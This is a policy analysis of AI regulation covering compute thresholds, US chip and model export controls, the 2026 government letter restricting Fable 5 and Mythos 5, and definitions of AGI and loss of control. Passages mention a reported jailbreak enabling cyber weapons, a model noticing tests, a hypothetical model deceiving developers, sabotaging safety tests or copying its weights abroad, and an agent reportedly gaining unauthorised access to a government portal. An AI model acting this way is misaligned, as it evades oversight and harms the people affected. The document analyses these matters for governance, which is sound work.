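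The total excludes compute used when people run the model. The model above performs about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write a 1,000-token answer, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ if it first works through the problem for a million tokens. A customer can also run many copies at once and keep the best result. The longer effort may solve a problem that the short answer could not, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. The law treats both uses identically because the model's training compute is the same.

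The format of the numbers creates a smaller distortion. SB 53 counts every operation equally, whether the chip uses 8-bit numbers or the more precise 16-bit ones. Chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast, so a developer that switches to them could double its legal total in the same training time without a comparable improvement in the model. A developer near the threshold would have a reason to stay with 16-bit training.

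### Is compute still a good first filter?

In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), the best-known defence of compute thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look. Compute roughly tracks capability, is cheap to measure and is known before training ends. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a company that uses less compute usually gets a worse model. Heim and Koessler would use the threshold to trigger notifications and evaluations, and would base the choice of safety measures on evidence about the model itself.

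Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, criticized compute thresholds the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to fail. Data quality, distillation and extra compute during use can all improve a model without appearing in its training-compute total. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends that they adjust the numbers as models change and combine compute with other measures of risk.

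Hooker also pointed out that recent small models outperform much larger old ones. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because a small model can still use a lot of training compute. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the standard formula. BLOOM, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on only 366 billion tokens and took about 3.9 × 10²³. The smaller model used nearly twice as much compute, so ranking the two by training compute would have put them in the correct order.

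The Claude models are much better evidence for her, because they were at the frontier when Anthropic released them and a 10²⁶ filter misses them. Passing a harmless model to the regulator wastes time on an evaluation, but missing a dangerous one is worse because the regulator may never look at it. A first filter should therefore be set low enough to catch some harmless models too. The US drafters set theirs above every model known in 2023, which suited the aim of sparing industry but not that of finding risky models early.

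Training compute predicts misbehaviour even less reliably than it predicts capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that SB 53 would not cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using 37 billion parameters per token, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, one-thirtieth of the law's threshold. Anthropic found a related pattern in four models that went through the same later training. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested. A more capable model can still do more damage when it misbehaves, so these results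 are a reason to examine smaller models as well as larger ones.

Heim and Koessler's practical arguments have held up better. Anthropic knew its own totals, and a developer can still estimate them before a run begins. Compute is also harder to manipulate than pretraining loss, the leading alternative. Kaplan warns that a laboratory could make its loss look worse and sacrifice almost nothing, for example by changing how training ends, because customers don't pay for low loss. A laboratory that performs fewer operations does give something up. The claim that outsiders can check the figure looks weaker after Nesov's fourfold error, though an inspector with access to a company's records could do much better than someone working from prices and chip counts.

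Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers, according to 机器之心. This would add little burden for small companies in California, because the heavier duties would still apply only above $500 million in revenue. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the current thresholds for being clear and narrow, and a lower one would be just as clear. But at a sixfold yearly gain, the change would offset only about 15 months of progress, and the lower threshold would still not have covered DeepSeek-V3, one of the best openly available models of late 2024.

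Hooker is right about fixed numbers, and Heim and Koessler are right that compute is a convenient way to set aside the thousands of models that nobody needs to examine. The state and Korean laws also make compute the final test of whether a model is covered, a use neither side recommends. In the EU, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model below the threshold, but under SB 53, no official can bring in a model that falls short of 10²⁶, regardless of its test results.

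California may soon rely less on training compute. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include baseline standards for all AI developers and independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work with the legislature on them from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

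## What counts as a controlled item in export law

The US government also restricts AI through export law, which regulates what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces most of these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS defines advanced chips with precise formulas, but it currently enforces no general definition of which AI models need a licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless required a licence for two Anthropic models, which it identified by name.

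### A list, a licence and a check on the buyer

An exporter first looks for its product on the US Commerce Control List, where advanced AI chips, for example, have the code 3A090. The entry and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security also publishes how it will treat applications, such as with a "presumption of denial". The exporter also has to consider who will use the product and for what. An ordinary office computer can go to most buyers in China without a licence, but not to a Chinese military intelligence agency.

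A controlled item can be a physical product, software or "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use something. An item can be exported without leaving the country. If a company in California gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to China. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

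BIS can also require a licence without changing the list, by sending a company a private notice, called an is-informed letter, that names the item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before publishing a broader rule.

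### The formula for chips

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Its stated aim, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), was to keep China from using them to modernise its military and expand surveillance. Since nobody can tell from a chip whether its buyer will design missiles with it, BIS chose speed as a proxy:

total processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of each operation

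The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same score (624 × 8). The formula therefore avoids a distortion in California's SB 53, which counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition made sense because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. But Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed as the A100 and also scored 4,992. It was legal to sell because it exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second.

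In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced. This brought in the A800. BIS also added a second measure to "preempt future workarounds":

performance density = total processing performance / chip area in square millimetres

The area used to calculate density includes only the parts of the chip made with advanced transistors. Without the density limit, a manufacturer could have split an A100 into two chips and sold them as a pair. Each chip would score only 2,496, but it would also have only half of the A100's 826 square millimetres, so its density would still be about 6.0, above the new limit of 5.92.

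| Class of chip | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a), first test | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper (3A090.a), second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b), first test | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b), second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

BIS added the lower class because chips below the 2022 line were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to a passage that Export Compliance Daily quotes. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if they score under 4,800, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scored about 5,300, so the company made a slower version for China, which scored about 4,700.

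Nvidia also designed a new data-centre chip for China, the H20, which fell just outside both classes. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores 2,368, 32 points below the threshold in the first test for the lower class. Its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9, below the second test's threshold of 3.2.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
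|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |

The H20 was more useful than its score indicated. A chip running a finished language model often spends more time reading the model's parameters from memory than calculating, and the H20 had faster memory than the much more powerful H100. Although the published formula did not cover the H20, in April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or connection speed.

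### The H200 and rented chips

The current rule for China covers the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January. The H200 is still a controlled item, but the bureau now decides applications to export it to China case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

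A chip qualifies for this treatment if it scores under 21,000 and its memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes its score 15,832, more than three times the 2022 threshold. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900. BIS named both chips as examples and evidently chose the limit to include them.

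The exporter's shipments of the chip to China and Macau also can't exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and its sales to China can't delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must check the chip's performance, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Even when these conditions are met, approval depends on officials. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

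Chip formulas also failed to stop Chinese companies from renting time abroad on Nvidia processors they couldn't legally buy (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

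The rule requires a licence for the chip itself, depending on how the data centre will use it, so BIS avoided the legal difficulty of arguing that renting out a chip exports it. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will divert them. This requirement excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

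### Model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule

The only published US definition of a controlled AI model came in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added to the control list "'parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10²⁶ or more 'operations'". Anyone who has these parameters, also called weights, and enough chips can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards.

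The entry covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS gave three reasons for leaving out open models, whose weights anyone can download. It knew of none trained with that much compute, it considered them less capable than the best closed models, and it thought the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. Controlling open models would also have been legally difficult, because US export rules generally do not apply to published information. As a result, a company that needed a licence to store its weights in a foreign data centre could have published them worldwide without one.

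BIS also exempted closed models trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open model, reasoning that no one would have a reason to steal them. The threshold could therefore rise above 10²⁶ as open models improved, but it could not fall as training methods improved. The rule would have had the same difficulty with efficient models as California's law.

In one respect the Diffusion Rule was stricter than both SB 53 and the EU AI Act, because it partly counted distillation. Suppose a company trained a large private model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, then used 10²⁵ more to train a small model mostly on the large one's unpublished answers. Under the rule, the small model's total would include:

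- its own training, 10²⁵ operations
- the training of the large model, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations
- the operations that the large model used to write the answers.

The total exceeds 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the small model would have needed a licence. Parent models counted towards the total only if more than a tenth of the training operations used their private output.

By default, BIS would have denied license applications for most countries and approved them for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany. The rule also covered some closed models that companies trained abroad on chips made with American technology. But it imposed "no new restrictions" on using a model through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. It also exempted most foreign employees of American and allied companies from the rule on deemed exports.

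Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", according to Just Security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. BIS did not replace the rule's definition of a controlled model.

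### The letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The company had kept Mythos 5, which has strong hacking abilities, from wide release. On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a licence.

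The letter applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for every customer. The company could not reliably separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so Americans lost access too, although the letter did not require that.

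| | AI Diffusion Rule | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Use through an online service | No new restrictions | Licence needed for any foreign national |
| Foreign staff in the United States | Mostly exempt | Licence needed |
| Customers in allied countries | Presumption of approval for weights | No exemption |
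| Notice | Published four months before most duties began | Private, with immediate effect |

The letter gave a legal reason for the restrictions but few facts. Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain or use the models. Anthropic understood that the real concern was a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

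The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and repair its faults. The company said this had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

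More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported Anthropic in an open letter. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than competing models. If Anthropic was right about the other models, a rule based on capability would have covered them too. In *Members of Congress' Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations (2026)*, four representatives from both parties asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard.

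On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but it kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, announcing that exports of either model, including deemed exports, no longer needed a licence. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

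### Is using a model online an export?

The department's case depended on two claims: that a model is a controlled item and that letting someone use it is an export. The first is easier to defend, because weights are information that a person can copy and send abroad, and an is-informed letter can cover an item not on the control list. However, Mayer Brown points out that the department had never treated a model itself, and not just its weights or code, as controlled technology. The letter also did not identify the other controlled items that the models might help someone develop or use.

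The second claim is harder to defend because a customer of an online service sends questions to Anthropic's servers and gets answers, but never receives the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on foreigners inside the United States, for whom an export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is generally not an export, and those advisory opinions were still on its website when the letter went out.

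Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, it would give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency claims.

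The department could reply that repeated access can amount to a transfer. A foreign laboratory can distil a model by asking it millions of questions, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude that version. The comparison is useful but not decisive, because distilling a model may be cheaper than reverse engineering a large program. Even so, the risk of distillation would justify limits on very heavy use better than a ban on a Canadian lawyer asking one question.

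Rozenshtein suggests a narrower basis. If a model writes working attack code, the answer itself may be controlled technology, and the user receives it. This would fit the government's concern about hacking. But most answers, such as a recipe or a summary of a contract, contain no such code, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous ones. The letter also restricted the two models as a whole, not particular outputs.

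The letter also drew objections to its reach and the process behind it. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, but his letter covered people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Norway. He also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and the members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the consultation procedure attached to that power. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told a House committee in July that is-informed letters do not necessarily need the same review by other departments as a licence. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for new models.

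Anthropic might have argued that Fable 5 was exempt as published software, which Harvard Law Review considers plausible. That argument fits badly with the main one, because if an online customer never receives the model, it is hard to see how serving many such customers publishes it.

Legion, an American company that builds software for lawyers, challenged the letter in court on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) explains that Legion had lost access partly because some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. The department withdrew the restrictions a week later, so the court had little reason to decide the question quickly. On the arguments so far, the department had a fair case for controlling the weights, including foreign staff's access to them, but a weak case for controlling ordinary use.

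BIS could avoid some of these problems by publishing a definition. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify the technical features that concern it and list them under a temporary category for emerging technologies. Developers would then know in advance whether a model needed a licence. But a definition that used the 10²⁶ threshold might have missed Fable 5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in December that the company had used less compute than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and Fable 5 may be one of them.

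### Harm without an export

Export law is designed to keep useful technology from rivals, so it requires a licence only when something is about to reach a foreign country or person. An American who used Fable 5 to break into an American hospital's computers would commit a crime, but no export would take place. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, it could have complied with the June letter by blocking foreigners, even though the jailbreak would have remained available to more than 300 million Americans.

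Accidents are outside export law for the same reason. If an American company's AI agent deleted the records of an American bank, BIS would have no licence application to refuse. Export law also does not cover a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their safety tests on a server in California. A foreign researcher on the team might need a licence to handle the weights, but BIS would be deciding whether that person could pass them to another government, not whether the model was safe to run. Rozenshtein warns that restricting foreign staff could exclude some of the people best able to fix a dangerous model.

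If a model copied its own weights from the United States to a server in another country, that would be the kind of transfer export controls exist to prevent. But the licence system relies on a person or company to apply before sending something abroad, and in this case nobody would have decided to send anything. BIS might be able to penalise the developer afterwards for failing to secure the weights.

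## General intelligence, superintelligence and loss of control in national strategies

Export law does not deal well with a model that copies itself abroad, but governments do discuss such dangers in their AI strategies, usually as "loss of control". Some strategies connect it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as able as a person at most mental work, or with superintelligence, which would surpass the best human minds. Most of these documents define neither term, and hardly any legal duty depends on either.

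### Strategies that mention AGI

Britain was early to mention AGI in a national strategy. In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The strategy included no test for recognising such a system and did not require companies to do anything differently.

China's leaders use a more ambiguous term. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and preventing its risks. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, and Chinese translations of the EU AI Act use it in the second sense. A foreign reader could therefore take the statement as a plan for human-level machines or for better chatbots. The measures the city of Beijing adopted a month later mostly concerned computing power,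 training data and large language models, which favours the more modest reading.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It calls for research into AI control and interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. The plan therefore treats control mainly as an engineering problem that slows adoption.

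Congress went a little further. In July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced S. 2604 (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Pentagon. By December, the compromise defence bill had renamed it the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The final act required the Pentagon to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for a report to Congress, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025). Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold describe the committee's task as making Pentagon policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI and AGI.

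Lawfare points out that the act does not define AGI. The omission does little harm, because a committee studying future systems can consider several meanings at once. It would matter if Congress later imposed a duty that depended on the definition.

### Two bills that define superintelligence

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, has one of the few official definitions. An "artificial superintelligence" must have all of the following characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

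1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It potentially has the capacity to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, with unprecedented risks to humanity.

The third condition is much weaker than it sounds because of the words "potentially", "plausibly" and "easily". A coding agent with access to the software that trains its successor might satisfy it. Most of the disagreement would probably be over the second condition, since nobody has a list of all mental tasks from which to work out what "most" means.

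The bill uses a compute threshold to decide who must submit to testing, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains, rather than this definition. Developers above the threshold would have to join an Energy Department programme, which would test their systems for weaponisation and loss-of-control risks before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. The definition of superintelligence matters for the department's advice to Congress on permanent oversight, which could include nationalising projects.

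This division is sensible because officials could start testing without first agreeing on what superintelligence is. However, the programme would not have covered most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because its threshold is the familiar 10²⁶ operations. MIRI, which campaigns against superintelligence, supports the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) and finds only "a handful of small issues". The bill was still a proposal when AGORA collected its text in February 2026.

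Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would ban any AI system that meets its definition of superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that is able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by undermining the US government.

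The first description requires much less than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. "A broad range" is easier to reach than "most", and the system doesn't have to act autonomously. A chatbot that equals professionals at translation, programming and legal research might already qualify, so the ban could apply to products already on sale. The second description fits the danger better, but no laboratory can safely and fully test whether a model could overthrow a government. Officials would have to infer that ability from partial evidence, such as skill at hacking and deception.

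### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump made the vocabulary more confusing by ordering that "super intelligence" (SI) replace "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, while existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old one. For the order's purposes, SI includes everything in the 2020 statutory definition of AI, so in executive branch documents the term covers even email spam filters.

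The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The deadline was therefore 28 November. A week later, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that the meaning was still uncertain and that some agencies were still writing "AI". Trump had told reporters on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful".

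The change of name does not alter what any statute covers, but it could mislead people who understand "superintelligence" as AI companies use it, to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. A bill can avoid this confusion by defining the term, though diplomatic texts rarely include a definition.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed to

Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 produced two versions of one agreement. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American version, in which the countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the news site ChinaTechNews, compares this with the text from China's State Council, which is nearly identical but uses "AI" wherever the American text uses "SI".

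According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House announced that both sides had agreed to use the new term, SI. *Urgent* (2026), a short account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, doesn't use it. This difference matters little in practice as long as SI simply means AI. But if Congress defined SI more narrowly, American officials might think the dialogue covered only the most advanced systems, while Chinese officials expected to discuss all AI systems.

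The governments also agreed on a channel for "incidents", but neither published a definition of the word. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts might cover an AI-run attack on a power grid, but a government might not want to report a model that escaped from one of its own military laboratories.

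China prefers to say that AI should stay "always under human control". *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) takes the phrase from China's account of the September talks. China's Global AI Governance Initiative had already asked developers in October 2023 to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The phrase could mean that a person must approve each action, or only that someone can switch the system off. It also doesn't specify who that person is. A model that follows a criminal's instructions to attack a hospital is under human control, although Xi also spoke in September of guarding against malicious use.

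Trump resisted curbs in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account repeated its earlier phrase. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America did not find that commitment in any written statement from the talks.

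In an older, narrower agreement from November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It concerns a single decision, so each side knows what would count as a breach. To be equally clear, a general promise about AI would at least have to list the decisions or systems it covers. The US may resist such detail, since Kratsios warned in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

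### Britain's Manchester Compact

In 2023, Britain persuaded the European Union and 27 countries, including the US and China, to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Britain now wants a wider agreement, and on 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), his office set out the plan for a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain would pursue the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20.

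Burnham also warned of a point at which AI improves itself without human direction. "Human direction" is more specific than "human control", because an inspector could check whether a person had approved a training run's goals and budget. But direction is still a matter of degree. AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and a manager who approves a run without understanding its design directs it only formally. The compact has no published text that would settle such cases.

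### Two research definitions of AGI

Lawmakers who wanted a definition of AGI could borrow one from researchers. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, rank systems by how well they perform across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person
- Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
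- Expert: at least the 90th percentile
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile
- Superhuman: better than everyone, which is their definition of artificial superintelligence.

The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT as emerging AGI and judged that no system had reached the next level, competent AGI. It left the choice of tasks for testing systems to a future benchmark.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth 10 points, drawn from a long-established psychological theory of human intelligence.

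| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both definitions give uncertain results for the models of late 2026. The best models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which is at least "virtuoso" performance. But when Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, none met the standard it expects of employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Epoch's staff are probably better than the median skilled adult, so the models could still be "competent". An official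 could defend either that rating or the one below it by choosing different tasks.

On the Hendrycks scale, a straight line through the two scores gives roughly 73 points for December 2026, but progress may not be steady. A model with full marks for everything except storing long-term memories would score 90, since the paper does not accept a very long prompt as a substitute for memory. A developer could therefore stay below a legal threshold of 95 by selling a model that stores no long-term memories, however good it was at designing weapons. The average also gives speed the same weight as reasoning, which makes sense for describing a mind but not for measuring danger.

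### Whether a law should define AGI

The case against using AGI as a trigger for regulation is that the rules would take effect too late or never. A company might use a dangerous model internally for months before anyone measured it against the human median, and a model can help to build a weapon without being good at most other things. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, add that no sudden change in a system's effects would mark the arrival of AGI. Developers would have a strong incentive to dispute a finding that their system was AGI if it brought heavy duties.

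OpenAI's contract with Microsoft shows how hard it is to determine when AGI has arrived. The contract tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. The panel can reach a verdict, which weakens the claim that disputes would last forever. But the arrangement doesn't address delay, because the panel starts work only after a declaration.

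Supporters of a definition reply that lawmakers cannot prohibit or plan for something they cannot define. A rule based on capability could cover a superintelligent model that stayed below SB 53's compute threshold. A treaty to halt superintelligence development would also need to describe what countries must not build.

The objections are convincing against using AGI as the only trigger for regulation, but much weaker against using a definition to guide officials' preparations, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. Legislators who want a ban would do better to prohibit particular steps that inspectors can observe, such as letting a model train its successor without approval, than to wait for a system that everyone recognises as superintelligent.

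### Defining loss of control instead

Legislators could also define loss of control itself, regardless of the system's general intelligence. Official texts already address it in different ways. California's SB 53 makes "loss of control of a frontier model" a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but does not define the phrase. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill lists many behaviours, starting with acting contrary to instructions. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, describes systems that acquire outside resources, copy themselves, seek power and compete with people for control. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Britain commissioned with support from some 30 governments, applies the term only if a system operates outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

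These wordings differ in whether they cover a real incident. In June 2026, according to ChinaTechNews, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. The table is based on the assumptions that nobody was hurt and that the company could still stop the agent.

| Text | Would the portal incident count? | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, because nobody was hurt | Developers report incidents to the state |
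| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, if the agent exceeded its intended scope | Tests before deployment, if the bill passes |
| China's framework | Possibly, as acquiring outside resources | Voluntary guidance |
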